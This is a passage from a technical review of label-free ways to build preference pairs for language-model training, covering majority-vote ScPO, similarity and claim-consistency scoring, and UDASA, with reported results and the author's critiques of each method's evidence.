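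The saving comes with some loss of accuracy. For Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA, *Entropy Alone is Insufficient* reports an AUROC of 0.723 for the probe and 0.884 for full semantic entropy. The gap is smaller on BioASQ, at 0.697 against 0.737. For preference data, a probe is most useful as a first filter, because every prompt it keeps still needs at least two responses to form a pair. A probe predicts the uncertainty of the model it was fitted to, so a developer who trains the policy in several rounds would have to recheck the probe after each round.

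## Forming pairs by vote when answers can be matched

When a program can extract and compare final answers, vote share can rank the responses to a prompt without a judge. Prasad and colleagues build preference pairs from that ranking in self-consistency preference optimization, or ScPO. The method adapts self-consistency, an earlier technique that answers a question by sampling several solutions and returning the most common final answer. The extra samples multiply the computation needed for every question a user asks. ScPO uses the vote during training instead, so that a single response from the trained model is more likely to give the answer that would have won the vote.

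### From votes to a weighted pair

One round of ScPO has five steps:

1. The current policy samples $k$ solutions to each problem, usually eight, at temperature 0.7.
2. A program extracts the final answers and gives each response $y$ a score $V(y)$, the number of samples that share its answer.
3. The program takes the chosen response from those with the most common answer and the rejected one from those with the least common, at random in each case.
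4. The program drops the problem if the most common answer has fewer than $\tau$ votes.
5. The policy trains on the remaining pairs, with a frozen copy of itself from the start of the round as the reference model.

The updated policy then samples again for the next round. Prasad and colleagues stopped after two rounds in their main experiments because a third added at most 0.3 points. They also had a model write new problems in the style of four examples. These problems need no reference answers, and the threshold should remove many of the unanswerable ones, since samples are unlikely to agree on them.

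With $u$ for DPO's margin, measured against the policy at the start of the round, the loss on one pair is

$$\ell = -w\log\sigma(u) - \frac{\alpha w}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x), \qquad w = \frac{V(y_c)-V(y_r)}{k}$$

The first term is the DPO loss multiplied by the pair weight $w$, which is the vote margin. The second term directly raises the probability of the chosen response, whose length in tokens is $|y_c|$, and so works against DPO's tendency to lower the probability of both responses. Prasad and colleagues set DPO's constant $\beta$ to 0.5 and $\alpha$ to 1. For a chosen solution of 200 tokens, the DPO term's gradient with respect to the solution's log-probability is at first 50 times as large as the second term's. The two gradients become equal only when $u$ reaches about 4.6, so the second term matters mostly for pairs that the policy has already learned.

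Suppose five of eight sampled responses give one answer, two give another, and one gives a third. ScPO pairs one of the five with the response that gave the third answer, and weights the pair by $(5-1)/8 = 0.5$. The table shows other vote splits when the threshold is half the samples.

| Votes among eight samples | Votes for chosen and rejected answers | Pair weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 1 | 5 and 1 | 0.5 |
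| 4, 3, 1 | 4 and 1 | 0.375 |
| 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 and 1 | 0.375 |
| 4, 4 | 4 and 4 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 | dropped, below the threshold | none |
| 8 | no rejected answer | none |

The weight doesn't depend on the runner-up's votes, so vote splits of 4-3-1 and 4-1-1-1-1 get the same weight. With a low threshold, ScPO can give a positive weight to an answer that tied for first place. *PaceReasoner* (2026), a label-free method for training models to answer briefly, gives such ties zero confidence.

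Problems on which all sampled answers agree become more common as training makes the policy more consistent. Prasad and colleagues draw eight more samples at temperature 1.2 to find a rejected response for these problems. The procedure depends on exact matching, but *Semantic Voting* (2025) extends the pairing of highest- and lowest-voted responses to open-ended text.

### Results on mathematics and logic puzzles

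Prasad and colleagues trained the base version of Meta's Llama-3 8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. The unsupervised version of ScPO had no access to the training answers. They compared it with three other ways of using samples:

- Reward-model pairs set the response that ArmoRM, a public reward model, scores highest against the one it scores lowest.
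- Imitation trains the policy to reproduce solutions that reach the majority answer, without any rejected responses.
- True-answer pairs set a correct response against an incorrect one. This is the method of *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), whose loss ScPO adapts.

The semi-supervised version of ScPO combines true-answer pairs with vote pairs on problems the model wrote. The table gives test accuracy in per cent when the model always picks the most likely next token. Before training, accuracy was 41.17% on GSM8K and 14.46% on MATH.

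| Training method | GSM8K, round 1 | GSM8K, round 2 | MATH, round 1 | MATH, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model pairs | 48.67 | 50.11 | 18.06 | 18.08 |
| Imitation of majority answers | 53.53 | 56.71 | 16.78 | 16.96 |
| Vote pairs, all weights 1 | 58.53 | 62.62 | 15.92 | 18.74 |
| Vote pairs, weighted (unsupervised ScPO) | 61.03 | 63.91 | 17.36 | 19.72 |
| True-answer pairs | 61.41 | 64.29 | 18.64 | 20.32 |
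| True-answer and vote pairs (semi-supervised ScPO) | 63.61 | 66.64 | 19.88 | 20.48 |

Unsupervised ScPO gained 22.74 points on GSM8K and 5.26 on MATH over two rounds, and came within 0.6 points of training on true-answer pairs on both. The comparison slightly favours voting, because ScPO's second round included thousands of model-written problems and the true-answer method had none. On the original MATH problems alone, about 600 voted pairs passed the threshold in the first round, while true answers yielded 2,700 pairs.

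Training did more than teach the policy to reproduce its original votes. With a single response, the trained model was more accurate than the untrained model voting over eight samples, which scored 51.80% on GSM8K and 18.20% on MATH. Voting still improved the trained model's accuracy, but accuracy with voting fell slightly between the first and second rounds, from 71.49% to 71.11% on GSM8K and from 25.70% to 24.58% on MATH.

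The comparison with reward models is mixed. ScPO led by more than 12 points on GSM8K, but on MATH it trailed after one round and led only after two. Prasad and colleagues found the same reversal with Llama-3.1 8B, where ScPO scored 19.38% on MATH against 20.68% for reward-model pairs after one round, and 23.20% against 20.74% after two. ArmoRM had an advantage because its training data included the training problems from both datasets. Even so, it ranked a wrong response above a correct one more often than voting did. Voting produced more ties, but these do little harm because they have zero weight.

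On ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles unlike ArmoRM's training data, voting ordered 12.3 percentage points more pairs correctly than ArmoRM did. Two rounds of ScPO raised the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Llama-3 8B from 11.6% to 18.1%, while one round with reward-model pairs lowered it to 11.3%. Two samples rarely agree on every cell of a grid, so Prasad and colleagues drew 16 samples and required only two matching solutions in the first round. Only the test puzzles were public, so they trained on those, without solutions. The model was therefore tested on puzzles it had trained on, and the gain may not carry over to new ones. Training the model to imitate majority answers reached 16.8% on the same puzzles, so the other parts of ScPO added 1.3 points.

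### The weight and the threshold

Both the weight and the threshold rely on votes to predict correctness. Prasad and colleagues measured how well they do with Somers' D, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. It was 0.80 on GSM8K, 0.68 on MATH and 0.92 on ZebraLogic. On GSM8K, the correlation rose with the number of samples, from 0.39 with two to 0.65 with four and 0.89 with sixteen.

Setting every weight to 1 while keeping the same pairs lowered single-response accuracy in all four comparisons in the table above. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points on GSM8K and 1.44 on MATH in the first round, and by about one point on each in the second. These differences are small, given that the standard error of the difference between two accuracies near 60% on GSM8K's 1,300 test problems is about 1.9 points if the errors are independent. All four differences favor the weighted version, which is some evidence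 that the weight helps. But with voting over eight samples on MATH after two rounds, the unweighted version did better, with 25.58% against 24.58%.

Choosing the threshold means balancing the number of pairs against their quality. Prasad and colleagues varied it on MATH and used the true answers to measure the accuracy gap, which is the share of chosen responses that are correct minus the same share for rejected responses. Multiplying the gap by the number of pairs gives how many more pairs are correctly ordered than reversed.

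| Threshold | Pairs | Accuracy gap | Surplus of correctly ordered pairs | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1k | 6,700 | 18% | about 1,200 | 15.44% |
| 0.3k | 2,400 | 44% | about 1,060 | 16.34% |
| 0.5k | 1,800 | 57% | about 1,030 | 17.36% |
| 0.7k | 700 | 68% | about 480 | 14.76% |

With eight samples, a threshold of 0.1k removes nothing, because every answer has at least one vote. Raising the threshold to 0.5k discards almost three quarters of the pairs but only about 15% of the surplus, so most of what it removes is noise. At 0.7k the surplus halves and accuracy falls almost to that of the untrained model. That run also had fewer updates, about 440 (ten passes over 700 pairs in batches of 16) compared with about 1,100 at 0.5k. Training on 700 pairs drawn at random from the 0.5k set would show how much of the drop comes just from having fewer pairs.

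The weights were applied at every threshold, so they do not replace filtering. A pair chosen by a weak majority still gets a positive weight, and thousands of such pairs can together outweigh a few hundred reliable ones.

### How much of the gain comes from selection

The ScPO experiments include no random pairing, so they cannot show whether pairing the most common answer with the least common one beats random pairs labelled by the same vote. The two procedures often produce similar data. When eight samples split 5, 2 and 1, for example, 17 of the 28 possible pairs contain two different answers. In 15 of those 17, the chosen response gives the majority answer, as in ScPO, so random pairing rarely changes which answer the policy learns to prefer here. It does lose some contrast, with an average vote margin of 0.38 instead of 0.5, because it often picks the second most common answer as the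 rejected one.

Comparing the baselines gives a rough breakdown of the first-round gain, because imitation, unweighted pairs and weighted pairs all used the same numbers of problems.

| Change | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate majority answers | +12.36 | +2.32 |
| Add rejected responses and the DPO loss | +5.00 | −0.86 |
| Weight pairs by vote margin | +2.50 | +1.44 |
| Total gain | +19.86 | +2.90 |

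Most of the improvement on GSM8K therefore came from imitating majority answers. Some of that gain may reflect better formatting, since training started from a base model with no instruction tuning. The threshold, which all three versions share, added 1.92 points on MATH. The evidence suggests that each part that responds to how strongly the samples agree adds perhaps one to three points. It does not isolate the effect of using the least common answer as the rejected one.

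### Voting in later training methods

In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use vote pairs to train a policy on the same unlabelled questions it will be tested on. They sample 32 responses per question and form eight pairs for each update.

Their analysis separates two reasons for a wrong label. A small sample can produce a wrong majority by chance, or the policy's most likely answer can be wrong. Drawing more samples reduces errors from chance, but it makes a wrong label more likely when the policy's most likely answer is wrong. Suppose there are two possible answers and the policy gives the correct one 60% of the time. A majority vote then picks the wrong answer 27% of the time with nine samples and 12% of the time with 33. If the policy is right only 40% of the time, the same increase in samples raises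 the error rate from 73% to 88%.

Wang and colleagues address the first problem by adjusting how pairs from the same question share influence. If $\kappa$ is the vote share of the most common answer and $b$ is a constant, pair $i$ has a weight proportional to

$$\sigma(u_i)^{1/(b\kappa)}$$

A low vote share concentrates the weight on pairs that the policy already ranks in the labelled order. Those pairs have small gradients, so the update is smaller. With $b = 1$ and two pairs whose $\sigma(u)$ values are 0.6 and 0.4, the weights are 0.62 and 0.38 at a vote share of 0.8, and 0.84 and 0.16 at a vote share of 0.25. The weighted average of $\sigma(-u)$, which scales the combined update, falls only from 0.48 to 0.43. ScPO's weight cannot exceed the top vote share, so it would shrink the update much more. The adjustment has no effect on the first gradient step after sampling, when every $\sigma(u)$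 is one half.

In a test with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, replacing the adaptive exponent with a constant one lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 42.0% on AMC, a set of 83 competition problems, and from 73.3% to 72.3% on MATH-500. The drop on AMC is about three problems. Across five models and six benchmarks, Wang and colleagues' method matched or beat the best of three label-free baselines in 24 of 30 cases. Of those 24, it was ahead in 18 and tied in four, and in the other two every method, including theirs, collapsed during training.

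Training that keeps rewarding majority answers often collapses. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), one such run converged on a single wrong answer and its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found failures under prolonged training in every model tested except one specialised in mathematics. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes refinements that measure confidence in individual steps or filter out uncertain labels, but these still take their labels from the model's own answers.

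### Replacing the vote with execution

A computer can check sampled programs by running them, without counting votes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Iterative Preference Optimization for Enhanced LLM Reasoning*, sample ten responses per question from the policy and ten from the model it started as. They execute code and database queries, extract the answers to mathematics problems, and compare the results with known answers. A wrong response from the policy becomes the rejected one. The chosen response can be a correct one from the policy, a correct one from the starting model, or the reference solution, so a question can produce a pair even if the policy always gets it wrong.

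The "uncertainty" in their method, IUPO, does not measure disagreement among these samples. At each token $t$, it is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, plus a small constant:

$$\Delta_t = p_1 - p_2 + \epsilon$$

A larger value means more confidence. If $\Delta_t$ falls below 0.3, the method reduces the values for the next five tokens, on the reasoning that a model often continues confidently after a doubtful choice. With probabilities of 0.45 and 0.35, $\Delta_t$ is about 0.10, and the next five values are 0.08, 0.06, 0.04, 0.02 and 0. Li and colleagues define the loss by multiplying each token's probability by $\Delta$, so the logarithm is undefined when $\Delta$ is zero. In their gradient derivation, $\Delta$ multiplies the log-probability instead, which would make it a weight on tokens.

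Llama3-8B averaged 53.9% accuracy on six test sets after one round of DPO and 56.1% after one round of IUPO. IUPO without its uncertainty term reduces to DPO, so the difference mostly reflects that term. Two thirds of the difference came from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. After three rounds, IUPO averaged 57.4%, DPO 53.5%, and KTO, a method that learns from unpaired good and bad responses, 54.8%. IUPO's 49.0% on HumanEval was still well below the model's 59.2% before any fine-tuning, and its accuracy on MATH was only 0.4 points above one-round DPO's.

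Taking three times as many samples in one round worked almost as well as running three rounds, though Li and colleagues credit much of the improvement to repeated rounds. On three of the test sets, the larger single round averaged 53.9%, compared with 54.1% for three rounds and 52.6% for one ordinary round. The experiments support checking many samples by execution, but do not test whether disagreement among samples is a good way to select pairs.

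Checking solutions by running them usually requires known outputs to compare against, and voting can supply those too. Prasad and colleagues cite concurrent work by Jiao and colleagues that uses self-consistency to construct test cases.

### How voting compares with true answers

A checker can find correct responses that lose the vote. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that, for small open-weight models, picking the best of four samples beat the majority answer by 6 points on GSM8K and 12 on MATH-500. Each of those extra problems could supply a correct chosen response if the true answers were available, but voting produces a wrong label or no pair for them.

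Whether pairs are built from votes or true answers affects which problems are useful. In *HS-STAR*, Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025) estimated the difficulty of each problem for Qwen2.5-3B from 100 samples, then trained on DPO pairs built with true answers. Training only on problems that the model solved between 12.5% and 87.5% of the time did 0.2 points better than training on all of them. Using only the easier or only the harder problems did much worse. ScPO cannot use much of this middle range, because when fewer than half the samples are correct, a problem passes a threshold of 0.5k only if a wrong answer has at least half the votes.

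Voting can still work better than using true answers if it yields more data. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge responses to questions about images. They built some pairs from the majority answer and a random different answer, and others using true answers. The majority pairs gave results 8.6% and 9.5% better on two groups of test questions. Voting also produced more training examples per round, and its results worsened when the researchers used only as many examples as the true answers had produced. The judge learned by imitating written judgements, so the result may not apply to DPO.

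*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) made the closest comparison of majority-vote labels with true answers, although it used reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs. Qwen3-4B-Base was trained twice on the same prompts, with rewards for matching the majority answer in one run and the true answer in the other. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a single response on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points with majority labels and 26.2 points with true answers. The accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority labels and to 84.5% with true answers. Majority labels thus taught the model to give its usual answer more reliably, but true answers did more to correct that answer.

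Wilson and colleagues also compared update directions before training. In five models, the expected update from majority labels had the same direction as the one from true answers, within measurement error. Wrong labels on different problems pushed the update in unrelated directions and largely cancelled out, while correct labels reinforced one another. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the cosine between the two expected updates was 0.997, where 1 means the same direction. A control that rewarded the answer of one randomly chosen response still reached 0.961, although it gave the wrong reward to 18.9% of responses, compared with 7.5% for the majority vote. At least for a single update, then, most of the useful direction could be obtained without finding the majority answer.

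## Forming pairs from free-form responses

Voting works only when a program can check whether final answers match. Eight summaries of the same news article will all differ, so each gets one vote, every vote margin is zero, and ScPO has nothing to train on. To form pairs for summaries, biographies or advice, researchers have instead compared whole responses by similarity, scored them with other models, or split them into claims and counted how often the model repeats each one.

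### Similarity in place of matching

*Semantic Voting* is the closest of these methods to majority voting. It samples 64 responses to a prompt, clusters them by their embeddings, and keeps only the largest cluster, which removes off-topic responses. Within that cluster, the response with the highest average similarity to the others becomes the chosen response, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected response. Training then uses ordinary DPO.

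On translation and summarisation, this method improved almost every score for six Llama and Qwen models, but the gains were small where the starting model was already good. Qwen-1.5B gained 6.7 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, when translating from French. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained only 0.4 to 0.6 points on each of four languages, and its news summaries barely changed. Training with the chosen and rejected responses swapped in every pair nearly always left the model worse than before, so the original labels are correct more often than not. The same might be true of random pairs labelled by the same similarity score, but the experiments do not include them.

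Similarity picks out better responses, but the gain depends on the task. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal, 2026) compared the response nearest the centre of the largest cluster with one picked at random, without training a model on either. The central response was better by up to 17 percentage points on competition mathematics, up to 4 on programming tasks, and about one point of ROUGE-1 (word overlap with a reference) on news summaries. The gain was smallest on summaries, which a program cannot match to one another as it can the answers to mathematics problems.

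Another way around the problem is to vote on multiple-choice questions and rely on the training to carry over to open-ended ones. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) does this to make models answer cultural questions more consistently. Agreement rose by 13% to 31% relative to the untrained models, with similar gains on multiple-choice and open-ended questions. It remained much lower on open-ended questions. For Google's Gemma, chance-corrected agreement was 0.301 on open-ended questions and 0.669 on multiple-choice ones. The method trains for agreement, so higher agreement does not mean that the answers became more accurate.

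### How UDASA scores and pairs responses

Sun, Zhang and Zeng (2025), in *An Uncertainty-Driven Adaptive Self-Alignment Framework for Large Language Models*, combine a measure of disagreement with scores from two other models. Their framework, UDASA, has seven steps:

1. A single prompt asks the policy for five distinct responses to an instruction.
2. The semantic score $u_{\text{sem}}$ is one minus the mean pairwise similarity of the five responses' embeddings.
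3. An entailment model estimates the probability that the prompt implies each response. One minus that probability is the response's factual score, $u_{\text{fact}}$.
4. A safety classifier estimates the probability that each response is unsafe, which is its value score, $u_{\text{val}}$.
5. A weighted average combines the three scores into a total $u$ for each response.
6. The response with the lowest total becomes the chosen one, and a random one of the other four becomes the rejected one.
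7. The policy trains with DPO in three stages, starting with the pairs whose totals differ most.

The weights in step 5 come from a softmax over the scores themselves:

$$u = \sum_i \alpha_i u_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}, \qquad i, j \in \{\text{sem}, \text{fact}, \text{val}\}$$

The highest score gets the largest weight, so one bad score raises the total more than it would raise a plain average. Suppose five responses share a semantic score of 0.2. One has a factual score of 0.3 and a value score of 0.1, which gives a total of 0.21. Another has a factual score of 0.9 and a value score of 0.6, which gives a total of 0.65. If these two form a pair, their gap $\Delta u$ is 0.44.

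Each pair's gap determines its training stage. Pairs with a gap above 0.7 come first, because Sun and colleagues expect them to give clear signals. Pairs with a gap between 0.4 and 0.7 follow, and pairs at or below 0.4, which they regard as ambiguous, come last. The learning rate is $3\times10^{-6}$ in the first stage and $5\times10^{-6}$ after that, and every stage begins with 500 warm-up steps. The instructions come from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 requests with answers.

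### Results against RLAIF, RLCD and RAIN

Sun and colleagues re-ran three other methods that need no human labels. RLAIF uses a model's judgments instead of people's. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) generates one response from a prompt that encourages the desired behaviour and the other from a prompt that discourages it, so the label follows from which prompt produced each response. In *RAIN* (2023), the model evaluates its own partial text as it writes and searches for better continuations. This requires no training but takes about four times as long as ordinary generation.

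Each cell in the table gives GPT-4's assessment followed by that of ten human annotators. Harmlessness and helpfulness are scored from 1 to 10, and the other rows are percentages.

| Task and model | Untrained | RLAIF | RLCD | RAIN | UDASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, LLaMA 7B | 6.1 / 6.3 | 7.0 / 7.3 | 7.4 / 7.5 | | 7.9 / 7.9 |
| Harmlessness, LLaMA 30B | 6.3 / 6.5 | 7.1 / 7.2 | 7.3 / 7.5 | | 8.0 / 8.4 |
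| Helpfulness, LLaMA 7B | 5.9 / 6.2 | 6.4 / 6.7 | 7.0 / 6.9 | | 7.7 / 7.5 |
| Helpfulness, LLaMA 30B | 6.1 / 6.3 | 6.7 / 6.8 | 7.1 / 7.3 | | 7.5 / 7.6 |
| True and informative answers, Llama-2-Chat 13B | 68.1 / 67.5 | | | 71.6 / 70.9 | 75.7 / 76.0 |
| Positive film reviews, LLaMA 7B | 62.2 / 61.8 | | | 80.6 / 80.2 | 85.6 / 85.0 |
| Positive film reviews, Alpaca 7B | 72.3 / 72.6 | | | 92.3 / 91.7 | 94.2 / 93.2 |
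| Positive film reviews, Vicuna 7B | 64.2 / 65.5 | | | 88.7 / 87.1 | 90.7 / 89.5 |

UDASA leads in every row. Its lead over RAIN is smaller against the figures that *RAIN* originally reported, which are all somewhat higher than those from the re-run. The original figure for Alpaca 7B is 94.4%, slightly above UDASA's, and the original figure for true and informative answers is 72.8%, still below UDASA's.

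Sun and colleagues also varied the number of stages and removed each score in turn. The table shows averages of the GPT-4 and human assessments. Its first and last rows are averages of the main results above for the same models.

| Version | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | True and informative (%) | Positive reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 6.2 | 6.1 | 67.8 | 62.0 |
| One stage | 5.9 | 6.1 | 64.3 | 71.8 |
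| Two stages | 6.4 | 6.5 | 69.4 | 74.3 |
| Three stages, all scores | 7.0 | 7.2 | 74.2 | 82.6 |
| Four stages | 6.8 | 6.9 | 72.1 | 79.4 |
| Three stages, no semantic score | 6.7 | 6.3 | 67.8 | 75.6 |
| Three stages, no factual score | 6.6 | 6.7 | 67.4 | 76.7 |
| Three stages, no value score | 6.7 | 6.6 | 69.5 | 77.5 |
| UDASA in the main results | 7.9 | 7.6 | 75.9 | 85.3 |

Surprisingly, training on all the pairs in one stage left the model no better than the untrained one on three of the four tasks. Either nearly all of the improvement from staged training comes from the order of the pairs, or the one-stage run had poor settings. The amount of training may also differ, because UDASA limits each stage to one pass over the data or 3,000 steps, so more stages can allow more updates. Dividing the same pairs into three stages at random, with the same learning rates and step counts, would show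 whether sorting them by gap matters.

The full method scores 7.0 on harmlessness in the staging study, which used thresholds of 0.3 and 0.6, but 7.9 in the main results, which used 0.4 and 0.7. If the thresholds explain the difference, moving them by 0.1 has more than twice the effect of removing any one of the scores, and UDASA does worse than RLCD on harmlessness with the lower thresholds. Sun and colleagues chose 0.4 and 0.7 by comparing average harmlessness and helpfulness scores for LLaMA 30B, which they also report as results. Some of UDASA's lead on LLaMA 30B may therefore come from tuning the thresholds on the test results.

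Removing the semantic score lowered harmlessness by 0.3 points and helpfulness by 0.9. Given how the score is defined, it is unlikely that these drops occurred because disagreement among samples helps to find good pairs.

### What the semantic score can do

All five responses to a prompt share one semantic score, so that score alone cannot rank them. It is one of the three terms averaged into each response's total, and it also changes how much the factual and value scores count. Raising any of the three scores always raises the total, so a response that scores lower than another on both the factual and value scales has a lower total, whatever the semantic score.

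The semantic score does limit how wide the gap can be. Take a score of 0.4 and the most extreme pair possible, in which the rejected response scores 1 on both other scales and the chosen one scores 0 on both:

$$\Delta u = \frac{0.4\,e^{0.4} + 2e}{e^{0.4} + 2e} - \frac{0.4\,e^{0.4}}{e^{0.4} + 2} \approx 0.871 - 0.171 = 0.700$$

The unrounded gap is 0.6999, just short of the threshold for the first stage, so a prompt with a semantic score of 0.4 or more can never supply a pair to that stage.

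| Semantic score | Widest possible gap | Widest gap if both responses have a value score of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.34 |

As the right-hand column shows, two harmless responses can never have a gap above 0.58, so they never enter the first stage either. For a pair to qualify, the classifier must give the rejected response at least a 64% probability of being unsafe, even when the semantic score is zero and the factual scores differ as much as possible. Few responses to ordinary instructions are likely to meet that condition, so the first stage may be almost empty. Sun and colleagues do not report how many pairs each stage contained.

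In practice, the semantic score mainly moves prompts whose responses differ to later stages. Removing it leaves most chosen responses the same but widens many gaps, which moves pairs into earlier stages. The drop in helpfulness could come from that change in timing or from variation between training runs. It is very unlikely to come from worse choices between responses. Part of the disagreement is artificial, because UDASA uses a single prompt to request five distinct responses.

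The factual score has a different problem. It measures how far a response follows from the prompt, which is a reasonable test for a summary of a supplied article but not for an answer to a question about the world, because a question rarely implies its own answer. "What year did the Suez Canal open?" implies neither 1869 nor 1867, so an accurate entailment model would classify both answers as neutral and give both a factual score near 1, while a response that merely restated the question would score better.

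Sun and colleagues checked their scores on a single question, which asks why water is wet, using four replies that they wrote themselves. UDASA's totals were close to human ratings:

| Reply | Factual score | Value score | UDASA total | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It can flow, cover surfaces and leave traces | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| It is a mysterious force with power over everything | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
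| It is a solid | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| It is dangerous as well as wet, since it leads to floods | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Two of these totals are impossible under the published formula. Factual and value scores of 0.8 and 0.1 give a total of at least 0.44 whatever the semantic score, and scores of 0.2 and 0.7 give at least 0.39. The replies also have different semantic scores, since the sensible reply's is 0.1 and the "mysterious force" reply's must be higher for its total to reach 0.33. The software may therefore compute something other than what the paper defines, perhaps a separate semantic score for each response, which could be used to rank the responses.

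The widest gap among the four replies is 0.29, between the sensible reply and "it is a solid". Most people would find this pair easy, but UDASA would leave it to the last stage with the ambiguous pairs.

None of the comparisons includes random pairing. UDASA already picks the rejected response at random, so this baseline would change only the chosen response and directly test whether the one with the lowest total is better than a random one. UDASA's main results support its whole recipe of scores, stages and learning rates over three alternatives. They provide little evidence about whether choosing responses by disagreement helps, because the entailment model and the safety classifier determine nearly all the choices.

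### Voting on claims

A single score for a whole biography can hide the fact that it is right about a birthplace and wrong about a prize. A year before ScPO appeared, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues measured agreement on individual claims in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023). They used Meta's Llama-1-7B to sample ten short biographies of each of 296 people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 split every response into claims and turned each claim into a question, which Llama-1-7B answered 20 times. A program then grouped the matching answers. Each claim's score was the share of answers in the largest group, and each response's score was the average over its claims.

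Suppose a biography of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma mentions his instrument and his birthplace. If 19 of 20 answers agree on the instrument and 12 agree on the birthplace, the claims score 0.95 and 0.60, and the biography scores their average, 0.78. A biography that mentions only the instrument scores 0.95 and becomes the chosen response. The rule therefore trains the policy to leave out what it is unsure of as well as to avoid mistakes.

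Tian and colleagues used agreement to label pairs, not to select them. Ten biographies form 45 pairs, and the researchers trained the policy on all the pairs except ties.

The score is also flawed because the largest group of answers need not agree with the claim. A biography that calls Ma a flautist leads to the same question about his instrument, and if 19 of the 20 answers give the cello, the false claim scores 0.95. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025) point out in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* that the method ignores the claim after deriving the question from it. It therefore rewards a response for covering topics on which the model is confident, even if the response gets them wrong. Counting only the answers that match the claim would give the flautist claim a score near zero.

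Despite this flaw, the pairs improved accuracy. Tian and colleagues compared them with pairs labelled by a fact-checking model that had access to Wikipedia. The table shows the average number of correct and incorrect claims per response, and the percentage correct, for models built on Llama-2-7B.

| Training | Biographies | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.2 and 5.2 (70.1%) | 11.8 and 6.8 (63.5%) |
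| Llama-2-Chat, trained by Meta on human preferences | 19.0 and 6.4 (74.8%) | 9.6 and 5.5 (63.6%) |
| Pairs labelled by agreement | 11.3 and 2.1 (84.6%) | 11.4 and 4.8 (70.4%) |
| Pairs labelled from Wikipedia | 17.1 and 2.0 (89.5%) | 12.5 and 3.5 (78.3%) |

The paper's best-known results come from the Wikipedia pairs, which reduced the error rate compared with Llama-2-Chat by 58% for biographies and 40% for medical answers. By the same calculation, the agreement pairs reduced it by 39% and 19%. With Llama-1, agreement pairs raised the accuracy of biographies from 56.8% to 78.3%, but only by halving the number of claims, and correct claims fell from 13.8 to 10.6 per biography. The accuracy of Llama-1's medical answers hardly changed, from 63.0% to 64.2%.

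How Tian and colleagues extracted and grouped claims also affected accuracy. In a test with 12 answers per question, biographies were 84.0% correct when answers were matched by their words and 79.4% correct when GPT-3.5 judged whether answers were equivalent. They suspect that word matching makes errors in a consistent direction, which harms a ranking less than errors in both directions. Resampling only the names in a biography, instead of asking questions about whole claims, gave 69.3%.

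### Counting claims across existing responses

Asking 20 extra questions about every claim takes a lot of compute. Chen and colleagues' method, ACPO, avoids this by comparing claims across the responses themselves. It samples 30 responses to a question, treats each sentence as a claim, and clusters all the sentences by their embeddings. A sentence adds one point to its response's score if its cluster has at least two members and subtracts one point if it stands alone. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen response and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. A false claim that contradicts the model's usual answer should therefore lower its response's score, provided the embeddings distinguish the two.

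Building a pair from the sampled responses takes 3.3 seconds, compared with 23 minutes when GPT-4 extracts and verifies the claims. The threshold is lenient, though, since a sentence that appears twice counts as much as one that appears in every response.

Chen and colleagues trained two models on questions from LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers, and tested them on LongFact and on biographies. They compared ACPO with FactAlign, which trains on claims checked against Wikipedia. The figures are the percentage of correct claims, with the average number of claims in brackets.

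| Model and test | Untrained | FactAlign | ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, LongFact | 79.8 (121) | 83.3 (120) | 82.1 (144) |
| Llama-3-8B, biographies | 55.9 (61) | 57.1 (57) | 58.0 (68) |
| Phi-3-mini, LongFact | 78.0 (90) | 81.2 (114) | 84.6 (71) |
| Phi-3-mini, biographies | 41.7 (88) | 47.1 (101) | 51.8 (67) |

ACPO did better than FactAlign in three of the four settings, but its gains came with more claims from Llama-3 and fewer from Phi-3. Phi-3's samples contained three unrepeated clusters for every repeated one, so a typical extra sentence lowered a response's score and short responses tended to be chosen. Llama-3's ratio was 1.8 to 1, and its chosen responses were slightly longer than its rejected ones.

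Length alone does not explain Phi-3's improvement. When Chen and colleagues always chose the shortest response and rejected a random one, biographies contained only 11 claims and were 42.8% correct, close to the untrained model. When they chose the longest response instead, biographies were 41.3% correct. Both runs rejected a random response, but neither used random pairs labelled by the consistency score.

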